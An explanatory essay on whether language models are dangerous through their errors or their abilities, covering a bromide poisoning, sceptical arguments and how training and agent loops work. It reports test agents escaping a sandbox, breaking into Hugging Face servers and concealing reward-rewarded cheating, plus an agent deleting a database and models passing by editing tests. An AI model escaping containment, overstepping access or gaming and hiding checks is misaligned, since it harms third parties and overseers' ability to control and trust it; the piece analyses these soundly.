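# Language models as a danger: harm from their errors and harm from their abilities

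## What are the two worries, and how can they be told apart?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Such models run chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, and they increasingly write software and operate other programs. People have two main worries about them. The first is that the models are often wrong and people act on the errors. This is harm from failure, which happens because a system does its job badly. The second is that the models are becoming good at things that can hurt people, such as breaking into computers. This is harm from capability, which happens because a system does something dangerous well.

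### A poisoning and a break-in

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt was bad for him and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. He read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. For three months he ate sodium bromide, an early twentieth-century sedative, instead of salt. According to Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, he arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the top of the normal range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

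In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its unreleased models could attack computer systems when the models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the research organisation METR, describes how copies of OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days and coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 of them took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, citing OpenAI's own investigation, reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. OpenAI said that the break-in did not affect customer data or the running of the service.

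An explanation of the poisoning has to cover why a program gave bad advice, why the advice read like ordinary information, and why the man followed it. Those answers don't help explain the break-in, where the models found and exploited weaknesses in real systems, which takes skill. There we need to explain how a program that continues text acquired that skill and why it used it outside the test.

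The poisoning is a less clear example than its headlines suggest. The man told his doctors he had read that chloride could be swapped with bromide "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", according to Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health*. If so, the answer may have been dangerously incomplete rather than strictly false. The doctors had no access to the conversation and, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post, "will never be able to know with certainty" what ChatGPT's output was.

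That gap is common. Kaicheng Yang and other researchers argue in *Nature Health* that mistaken health advice from chatbots often leaves no trace that doctors or regulators could find, according to Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem*. Lawsuits sometimes make a chatbot's wording public. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a complaint alleging that ChatGPT found "no dangerous interactions" between an antihistamine and the stimulant Adderall, though that is one side's account. Known cases therefore probably understate harm from failure, and nobody can currently estimate by how much. By contrast, a break-in at a company that keeps logs is much easier to reconstruct.

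### Tokens, base models, post-training and agents

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Developers first train a model on next-token prediction. Given the tokens t₁, t₂, … tᵢ, the model assigns a probability to every possible token tᵢ₊₁, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions match real text more closely. For example, after the words "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent and "a" 2 per cent, and spread the rest over many thousands of other tokens. To produce a chatbot's answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

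A base model is a language model with this training and no other. The philosopher Millière (2025) describes in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* how erratic base models are. The original GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, often responded to a factual question by repeating it or writing variations on it, since a list of similar questions is plausible text. Base models also hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. And if someone gives a base model the title of a manual for making anthrax, it will probably write the manual, accurately if its training text included accurate instructions. Both worries therefore arise before anyone has built a product, because training rewards plausible text, which can be false or can be true and dangerous.

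Post-training is later training that rewards preferred answers or completed tasks. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions carried out properly. Then they typically use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely the more reward they earn. The reward stands in for what human raters preferred. Because of post-training, ChatGPT answers a question instead of adding more text to it, and politely declines to explain how to build a bomb. People disagree about whether "text predictor" is still a fair name for the resulting model.

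An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The surrounding software treats some of the model's output as commands, to open a file or run a program for example. It carries them out and adds the results to the text the model uses for its next prediction. An agent's mistake, unlike a chatbot's, can therefore do damage without a person acting on it. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, gives the example of a programmer who connects a model to a company's live database without checking its output. The model gets stuck and deletes the database. Carlini is a security researcher at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and he points out that he stands to gain from the success of these models.

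### Worse than useless, and catastrophic

A system is worse than useless when it leaves people worse off than they would be without it. This is a comparison, so an error rate alone cannot settle it. Suppose that a share *p* of a system's answers is right, that a right answer is worth *b* to the user, and that a wrong one costs *c*. The average gain per question is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which turns negative once *c*/*b* is larger than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a system that is right nine times in ten the limit is nine. If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one costs two hours, the user loses three minutes per question on average, in spite of the 90 per cent. If a wrong answer costs only half an hour, the same system is well worth having.

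The comparison also depends on what the person would have used instead of the model. The doctors in the bromide case thought it highly unlikely that a human doctor would have suggested sodium bromide, so ChatGPT compares badly with a visit to a doctor. But the man had studied nutrition at college and was determined to experiment on himself, and we don't know what he would have eaten if he had only had a search engine.

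Catastrophic harm means death or damage on the scale of a major disaster or worse, up to human extinction. Neither the poisoning nor the break-in came close to that. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar behaviour could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His company sells such systems, and no event has yet borne out his forecast, but it illustrates what people who worry about capability fear, which is the same conduct by more skilled systems. Harm on this scale could also come from a plain error, which could kill many people if someone had put the system in charge of dangerous machinery.

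A system can be useless for one purpose and dangerous for another, depending largely on who can check its output and how easily. A patient who gets one bad answer in ten usually cannot tell which one it is, whereas an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and may lose almost nothing if it failed. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, the probability that at least one of thirty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent.

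Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to keep failing on the same hard targets, but the effect is still large. Carlini cites CyberGym, a test from Dawn Song's group at Berkeley in which models look for known security flaws in about a thousand programs. The best model scored around 13 per cent when the group wrote its paper. By November 2025 Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, with thirty tries at each, reached 66 per cent. Part of that rise comes from a better model and part presumably from the retries, though a medical adviser that needed thirty tries would be worthless.

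### Would the harm shrink or grow?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor open their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) with a grid that sorts uses of AI by whether the technology works and whether it is harmful. Carlini reproduces the grid in his essay.

| | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | Auto-complete in a document editor | Face recognition for mass surveillance |
| **Does not work** | A chatbot that knows about five jokes | Software that claims to spot criminals from a picture of their face |

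Three of these examples come from Carlini's account. *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the surveillance example and describes it as AI that is "harmful even if it works well".

The grid is a good first way to sort harms, but it is hard to apply consistently. Carlini says he will discuss only the harms that language models cause because they work, but he soon discusses the deleted database, which was clearly a mistake. A language model has many uses. It works for some and fails at others, sometimes within a single conversation, so the answer to whether "it works" keeps changing.

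A more useful question is whether the harm would shrink or grow if the system became more accurate and more capable. Harm from failure should shrink, while harm from capability should grow. Illingworth put the salt question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none of them repeated the bromide mistake. The trial was small and informal, but its result fits this expectation. Deleted databases should also become rarer, at least per task. The harm from malware, however, should grow as models get better at reading. Criminals who hijack a computer have mostly encrypted its files and demanded a ransom. Carlini expects them instead to have a model read every file and write a blackmail letter based on whatever the victim is hiding, and he says that recent malware has begun to do this.

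"More capable" here means succeeding more often at difficult tasks. It doesn't include being better behaved, because then every harm would shrink with capability by definition and there would be nothing left to test. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure in the sense that the agent left OpenAI's test environment and OpenAI did not get what it wanted, but that doesn't make it a failure of capability as defined here. Whether models become better behaved as they become more skilled is a separate question, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer.

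The face-reading software shows another limit. Narayanan and Kapoor use "snake oil" for applications that do not work and perhaps cannot. If a face does not carry the information, no improvement in the system will help, and the harm will continue until people stop using the software.

Two complications remain. The first is that trust may grow with accuracy. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a machine that is nearly always right gives them little reason to check. Suppose that a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and that its users act on 5 per cent of its answers unchecked. Then, if the errors fall evenly, half a per cent of all answers are both wrong and acted on. Now let the error rate drop to 1 per cent while the unchecked share climbs to 80 per cent. The figure rises to 0.8 per cent, and the system has become more accurate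 and more harmful together. (These numbers are invented. The real ones are an empirical matter.)

Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes OpenAI's service terms, which require users of its healthcare product to verify the output every time. This is sound advice but tedious to follow. Illingworth complained that the four chatbots gave good answers and that he could not see the gaps in them, and a trusting reader misses such omissions.

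Some harms fit neither class. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. It figures in the lawsuits that Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* surveys. A chatbot that soothes someone out of seeing a doctor succeeds at pleasing the user but gives bad advice. Another is the demand for electricity. Carlini expects it to raise household bills near data centres, and to raise them more as models improve, because the models' owners will pay more to run them. That harm grows with capability, but it does not come from anything dangerous that a model does.

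### Who holds what

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose book Carlini quotes, consider the catastrophe scenarios fake and want attention on the people these systems already harm. Narayanan and Kapoor worry far more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do on its own, according to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, objected to letting the extreme scenarios distract from more immediate concerns, though it did not dismiss them outright. In 2025, Millière thought the best models of the day could do significant harm, especially if people misused them, but raised no immediate concern about catastrophe. Amodei thinks catastrophic damage could be months away and wants the industry to slow down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that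 if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

Carlini thinks both dangers are real and the same community should work on both. He attributes much of the disagreement to different forecasts: people who fear catastrophe expect models to surpass humans at nearly everything, while people who focus on present harms often expect progress to level off within a couple of years. In late 2025, he could not say which would happen.

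## Does it follow from predicting text that a system cannot be dangerous?

Some sceptics argue that because a language model predicts text, it cannot cause a catastrophe, however good it becomes. In 2023 a group of AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One sceptic replied in TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?*, "Guessing the next word is just not sufficient to take over the world." The writer added that making the models much larger would not change what they are.

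By 2026 part of this case had changed. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone, a columnist at TechCentral.ie replied that "AI cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind," which a sceptic could have written in 2023. But the columnist found language models surprisingly useful, thought the Hugging Face break-in extremely bad, and allowed that autonomous weapons, or easier design of weapons of mass destruction, might conceivably end humanity. Sceptics who had argued in 2023 that the models were too weak to be dangerous could now argue that they are mindless and that the danger lies with the people who misuse them or leave their servers badly protected.

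The sceptics need to show that prediction rules danger out, and one dangerous predictor would refute that. Harmless predictors, such as a program that forecasts rain, show only that prediction does not guarantee danger. The writer in TechTalks has a good argument, but only for this weaker claim. Suppose someone says that a computer able to reason would describe the solution to a puzzle, that this computer has described it, and that it can therefore reason. This is the same fallacy as concluding from Abraham Lincoln's death that a robot shot him, because something else may have produced the result. So a right answer proves neither that a model reasons nor that it doesn't, yet the writer goes on to treat it as known that predicting words is not reasoning.

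Scott Alexander disputes the stronger claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by comparing language models to brains. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by predicting what the senses will detect next and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If the theory is right, training on prediction helped to make human beings, who can be dangerous. Alexander calls the analogy very close but not exact, and brains also have hunger and fear, which no one trains into a language model. Still, the comparison shows that "it only predicts" is not enough to show that a system is harmless. Sceptics have to name something that danger requires and prediction leaves out. They have proposed understanding, goals, and the ability to surpass the people who wrote the training text.

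### "It understands nothing"

Laid out in full, the argument from understanding runs like this:

1. A language model learns only from the form of language, that is, from strings of words.
2. Nobody can learn what words mean from their form alone.
3. So a language model does not understand what it reads or writes.
4. A system that does not understand what it is doing cannot do serious harm.
5. So a language model cannot do serious harm.

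The best-known argument for the claim about meaning is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, formally a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use *e* to communicate. To understand *e* is to recover *i*. Text contains *e* but not *i*, so in their view a system trained only on text has nothing to learn the relation from.

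They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. While A makes small talk, she notices nothing. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in answer to similar-looking messages, and A interprets the reply as meaningful. Then a bear chases A. She has a couple of sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a stick or a bear is.

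Bender and Koller use the story to argue that the octopus lacks understanding, not that it is harmless. The octopus harms A by taking the place of her friend at the other end of the cable, who might have known what to do with the sticks.

In a more demanding version of the argument, a system's understanding shows in what it can do. Bender and Koller predict that a system that learns only from form will fail any sufficiently sensitive test, because it cannot connect its words to the world. They typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" If models always failed this way in new situations, they would also be poor at most dangerous tasks, and the claim that a system without understanding cannot do serious harm would be far more plausible.

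But this is now a claim about ability, and people can check it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face connected their output to real servers well enough to take control of one. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that their argument never covered such systems, since they exempt models whose training data goes beyond pure form. As a borderline case, they discuss a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub. They argue that it would not learn to run a program, because the code does not show what happens when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that programmers also publish tests, which state what result a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller granted that tests supply a little grounding, provided that the developer has equipped the model to recognise them. An agent gets much more grounding than that, because it runs the code and reads the result. So either the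 argument does not apply to agents, or its prediction about them was wrong.

The phrase "stochastic parrot", which people often cite as a reason not to worry, comes from a paper about the harm language models can do. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a system that works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means that chance plays a part.) The paper then lists damage such a system could do. The system needs no understanding to do this damage, because its readers supply it. Some of the harm comes from failure. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them". Other harms depend on the system working. Extremists could have a model write posts in the voice of a conspiracy theorist and fill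 a message board with them, so that a recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. Personal information in the training data was also easier to extract from larger models than from smaller ones, so this harm grew with model size.

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal argue that "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". They have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from talk of apocalypse, claim no special knowledge of AI, and doubt that it is close to consciousness. They are writing about consciousness and volition rather than understanding, but their point applies to understanding too. If a program gets through a company's defences, the company has been breached whether or not the program understood what a company is.

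The argument therefore fails, because a lack of understanding doesn't prevent a system from doing harm. Bender and Koller may still be right about meaning as they define it, but their work is more useful for predicting where a model will fail its users than for showing that it can't hurt anyone.

### "It wants nothing"

The argument from goals is the one the TechCentral.ie columnist relies on:

1. A language model only predicts tokens and wants nothing.
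2. Only something that wants an outcome can pursue it.
3. So a language model cannot pursue harm.

Even if this argument were sound, it would cover only part of the danger. It is meant to rule out misalignment, in which a system pursues something that its developers or users did not intend. But a chatbot can harm someone without intending to, as happened to the man who ate bromide, and a criminal can use a model to break into a bank without the model having any such goal of its own.

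Carlini accepts that a language model does not want anything, since "It is math and statistics." He compares it to Stockfish, the best chess program, which does not want to win either but makes moves that bring it closer to winning from whatever position it faces. A language model might likewise act repeatedly in ways that further some harmful end. If it caused the same damage from many different starting points, that consistency would distinguish its behavior from an accident like the deleted database.

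Yudkowsky and Soares also use the chess program, and they treat whether it really "wants" to win as a question about how to define the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects to that answer. It suggests that the answer may be a retreat from predicting that AI systems will develop malign intentions to insisting that it is irrelevant whether they do, and it argues that wanting makes a difference to what we should predict. This objection has some merit. A person who badly wants to win at chess might distract the opponent or bribe the referee, but Stockfish pursues victory only through its moves on the board. It does so because programmers built it to search for winning moves. Carlini's comparison therefore shows that something can pursue an outcome without wanting it, which is enough to refute the argument as stated, but it doesn't explain how a text predictor would come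 to behave like that. There are two main answers.

One account is that the model plays characters. Janus, a pseudonymous writer, proposed this for GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, in the September 2022 essay *Simulators*. *Janus' Simulators*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes three designs for an advanced AI that earlier researchers had debated: an agent that pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie that carries out one order and waits for the next, and an oracle that answers questions. Janus thought GPT was none of these. It continues texts, and what it does depends on the text. The post gives an example from Janus in which a user asked a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. On this account, the model was continuing a text that contained a question the first time, not trying to answer it,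 and a text about a super-smart AI continues differently.

Janus calls GPT a simulator, by analogy with physics. The laws of physics have no goals but govern creatures that do, and a model with no goal of its own can similarly produce the words of somebody who has one. Murray Shanahan and colleagues gave a related account in 2023, in which a chatbot plays a role, so we can describe its apparent deceptions without crediting it with human motives.

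A simulated villain is only fiction as long as its output is just text on a screen. In an agent, the villain's next line may be a command to copy a password file, and the computer will copy it. The Hugging Face agents broke into a real company's servers. The TechCentral.ie columnist dismisses them as a simulation of thought copying hacker games. That may be a fair description, and it fits Janus's account well, but a system that fits it can still be dangerous.

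The account is also mildly reassuring. The character a model plays depends on the text that sets it up, and a model that can play a burglar can play a librarian just as easily. If nothing holds the model to one role, sustained, planned harm seems less likely than a brief harmful episode.

The other answer is that prediction turns into steering, which means acting so as to bring about one outcome rather than another. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives several reasons. The simplest concerns post-training. ChatGPT may predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word and still finish it with another punchline, because its later training penalised swearing. The output is then no longer a pure prediction of what a person would write. (How much this later training changes a model is a subject for the next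 section.)

They also claim that pure prediction would eventually lead to steering, even without such training. To predict complicated people in a complicated world, a model would have to direct its own attention to what matters. And the best way to predict something is often to intervene in the world, as a scientist does by running an experiment. The first point is plausible but weak, since directing attention inside a calculation is very different from directing events. The second is hard to apply to a base model, because the documents it trains on already exist. The next word stays the same whatever the model outputs, so training never rewards an attempt to make the world fit the prediction. A base model might still acquire such a habit as a side effect, but that is speculation.

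Reward for completed tasks is a stronger explanation, and the Breakthrough Journal article uses it to account for the Hugging Face break-in. The article argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. By its account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, which reinforced both the cheating and the cover-up. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, a virtually unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. This is a good explanation, and it does not rely on the agents having desires. It also describes what Carlini has in mind, because the training produced a system that keeps finding ways to reach an end its developers did not choose.

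The same writers reject the word "misalignment" as incoherent because people use it both when a model follows an instruction (to make a bioweapon, say) and when it ignores one. But a model cannot satisfy both a user who asks for a bioweapon and a developer who forbids it, so the word is ambiguous until someone specifies whose intention counts. Their stronger argument is that every high-profile incident has involved models in training or under test, in conditions meant to push them to their limits, and that nobody has clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in a released product with reasonable safeguards.

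A system can therefore be dangerous even if it wants nothing. It is still uncertain how long a model's goal-like behaviour stays consistent and how far it carries over to new situations. A base model that drifts from one character to another is unlikely to cause sustained harm. The risk is higher with an agent that was rewarded in training for finishing long tasks.

### "It cannot surpass the people who wrote its text"

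The writer in TechTalks also argues that models could never exceed human intelligence, because everything they "know" comes from the writings of fallible humans or from human feedback. Together with the step that leads from there to safety, the argument is:

1. A language model learns to imitate text that humans wrote.
2. An imitator cannot exceed the people it imitates.
3. So a language model cannot exceed humans.
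4. Only a system that exceeds humans could cause a catastrophe.
5. So a language model could not cause a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting all the text on the internet could take more intelligence than even the smartest person who wrote any of it had, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The writer might pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a model that reads 8,633 and has to predict what follows must find the factors. If the primes had several hundred digits each, multiplying them would still be easy, but factoring the product would be practically impossible. Human error is a less artificial example. People make slips without effort, but predicting a particular person's next slip requires knowing that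 person very well.

The website If Anyone Builds It applies this to science. In its example, a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before answering. A transcript posted online contains the answer but not the thinking. To predict a new answer correctly the first time it appears, a model would have to work out how the professor understands the question, what the professor knows, and how that knowledge applies. A model that could do this reliably could do physics at least as well as the professor.

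A model can predict most of the words in a physics professor's transcript by knowing how professors talk, and get wrong only the few words that contain the physics. Training pushes it to get those words right too, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made related objections, although they accepted that human ability is not an upper limit. One accused Yudkowsky of arguing for a claim about the training task and then drawing a conclusion about the trained model. Others disputed his statement that the task is "harder than being an actual human". Many tasks, such as chess and calculating the digits of pi, can be done better than humans do them, but that doesn't show how well a given system will do them. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers.

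His argument therefore only removes the reason for believing in a ceiling. Even that can be surprising. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* says its writer was confused about it for a long time.

In a chess experiment, some language models outplayed the people they had learned to imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on records of human games from the website Lichess. The models saw the moves and results as text, but not a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. The first two models both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third did not surpass the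 players it had learned from.

The explanation resembles a majority vote. Suppose that in some position players find the best move four times in ten, and that their other choices are spread evenly over six bad moves. A perfect imitator will copy these proportions and play the best move 40 per cent of the time, which is no improvement. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their setting, in which every player contributes equally to every kind of position. The imitator's expected score *R* is then simply the average of the players' scores, and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it:

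*R*(imitator) = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k* ≤ the best player's *R*.

The improvement comes from a setting called temperature (τ), which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens when picking one. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the best move in the example goes from 40 per cent to 73, and at τ = 0.1 the model plays it almost every time, so the scattered mistakes cancel out. The chess models reached their highest ratings at τ = 0.001, and most of the gain came from a small share of positions, probably the ones that decide games.

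This works only if the mistakes differ. If six players in ten fall into the same trap, the losing move is the most likely one, and at a low temperature the model will play it every time, which makes it worse than the players. Zhang and colleagues found that their models did not surpass their sources when the data was less varied, and they connect this with the failure of the 1500 model. They claim only to have explained how a model can avoid its sources' errors. A rating of 1500 is modest, about the strength of the lowest Stockfish setting in the experiment. By the same logic, a model might describe a dangerous procedure more reliably than most of the people who wrote about it, but voting could not supply a step that all of them had left out.

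Cancelling errors is one way a model might outperform the sources it learned from, and other ways may take it further. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways: skill denoising, which cancels errors; skill selection, which roughly means using whichever source is good at a given question; and skill generalization, which roughly means combining what different sources know to do something none of them could. The study tested these in an artificial world of facts with simulated experts and found that varied data helps. How much each occurs in a large commercial model is a separate question.

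The experiments show that an imitator can exceed those it imitates. But the argument's bigger mistake is to assume that only a superhuman system could do catastrophic harm. According to an article in Breakthrough Journal, the agents at Hugging Face often used methods that human hackers have used for decades, but an unusual number of agents worked at once. Carlini makes the same point about surveillance. Following one person around a city used to take at least a few people, so no government could follow everyone. A model that reads reports no better than a human analyst removes that limit, because the government can run as many copies as it can pay for.

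The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more careful case for a ceiling in his exchange with Alexander in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that sceptics have repeatedly put the limit just above what the models of the day could do. For example, GPT-4 could say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another, which GPT-3 could not. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but knows of no argument that it must do so just short of human level.

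Alexander's reply answers the first half of Pinker's point better than the second. Reading cannot reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run, unless the result follows from what people already know. This limits a system that only reads, though less so in mathematics and software, where a model can do the work on a computer. Alexander cites an unreleased OpenAI model that, he writes, recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. If the solution is correct, the model did not find it in anyone's writing. But it is weak evidence of what imitation can achieve, because OpenAI's recent models have also had a great deal of training that was not imitation.

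## How far is "autocomplete" still a fair description of these systems?

*Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson for students by Bergstrom and West, describes large language models as vastly more powerful versions of a phone's autocomplete. It asks the reader to finish a sentence in which a horse and a cow eat their fill of grass and return home to the ___. Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* calls the idea that AI only predicts the next word "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely literally false but always misleading. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, titled an essay *AI isn't "just predicting the next word" anymore*.

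"Autocomplete" was once a fair description, as the word "anymore" in Adler's title rightly implies. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 were trained only to predict text. Developers have since added a second kind of training with a different target, and software that turns a model's output into actions.

### Training on text

In the first stage, a training program runs the model over text that people have written and scores its prediction of each token. The score, called the loss, is

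loss = −[log *p*(*t*₁) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)],

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. A lower loss is better.

Suppose a document contains the words "returned home to the barn." and the model has been given the text up to "to". Three tokens remain: "the", "barn" and the full stop. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss on these tokens (with natural logarithms) is 0.22 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 1.02. If it had given "barn" a probability of only 0.05, the loss on that token would have been 3.0 and the total about 3.3. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a lower loss means that the model assigns a higher probability to the whole passage.

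A separate program then adjusts the model. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, it works out which of the network's connection strengths to change, and by how much, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. "Stable" would have suited the horse and the cow as well as "barn", but the program raises only the probability of the word in the document. The formula also has no term for truth (see the next section).

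At this stage, "autocomplete" describes the task exactly, but it doesn't describe what goes on inside a network that has become good at it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a child who hears a teacher say "three plus three is…" and learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts the teacher's next word.

### Training on results

Recent "reasoning" models, which write out a long working before they answer, also go through reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the version that relies on automatic checking. The model receives a problem *x* and writes an answer *y*. A checker gives a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training looks for the model with the highest average reward, often minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it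 started as:

*J* = average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × *D*.

The drift *D* is the average of log(*p*new(*y*) / *p*start(*y*)) over the new model's answers *y*, and β sets the weight of the penalty on drift. Developers can drop the penalty by setting β to zero.

A forum thread in the training data might contain the question "What is 17 × 24?" and the reply "398, easy". Training on that text makes the model more likely to answer "398", even though the answer is wrong. (Other documents presumably give the right answer, so the model has to divide its probability between them.) In reinforcement learning, the model gets the question without the thread and writes several answers of its own, and a checker compares the final figure in each with 408. "398, easy" scores 0. "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408" scores 1, and so does a page of half-sentences and false starts that ends in 408, even if no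 person would have posted it. Training then makes the tokens of the successful answers more likely.

The penalty limits how far the new model drifts from the starting one. Suppose the starting model is right 30 per cent of the time and the new one 90 per cent, with nothing else changed. Then *D* = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. With β = 0.1, *J* rises from 0.30 to 0.82. With β = 1, it would fall to 0.11, because the penalty would outweigh the gain in right answers.

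For any β above zero, the best possible model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.1, a right answer gains a factor of about 22,000 over a wrong one, so a right answer that the starting model would write once in a million tries comes up about once in fifty. In practice, training may never produce this model, because the model learns only from answers it writes during training, and if the one-in-a-million answer never comes up, it is never rewarded.

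After this training, the model still computes a probability for every possible next token in the same way as before. But the probabilities no longer estimate what a person would write, and they don't predict the text of any document.

### The loop around the model

The software that turns a model into an agent starts with a text containing the task, a list of tools and the format for calling each one. When the model's output matches that format, the software pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the output contains no call or the software reaches a limit.

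A model asked to repair a program might first request a run of the program's tests. One test fails, and the error message gives a line number. The model opens the file, changes that line and runs the tests again. The network's connection strengths usually stay the same during this process, so the agent's progress exists only in the growing text and in any files it has changed. Once the text is too long for the model to take in, the software has to cut or summarise it, and the result can depend heavily on how well it does so.

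Developers can apply reinforcement learning to the entire loop. They give a reward if the tests pass at the end, and training makes the whole successful sequence more likely, including its commands. The model receives the same reward if it made the tests pass by editing them. This is very different from predicting what somebody wrote on a website, though the model still produces each command one token at a time.

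### A board inside the network

People who call a model autocomplete often mean that it only knows which words tend to go together. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Emergent World Representations*, using a network small enough to study. They trained it to continue records of games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid of 64 tiles and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them. The network received only sequences of moves, with each move represented by one of 60 arbitrary tokens. It was not given the board, the rules or any indication that the tokens for C4 and B4 were related.

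After training on 20 million random legal games of Othello, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

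They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network by training a probe, a small separate classifier, to identify from the network's internal activity whether each tile was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent of tiles. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26 per cent when used on an untrained network, so the low error rate was not due to the probe alone.

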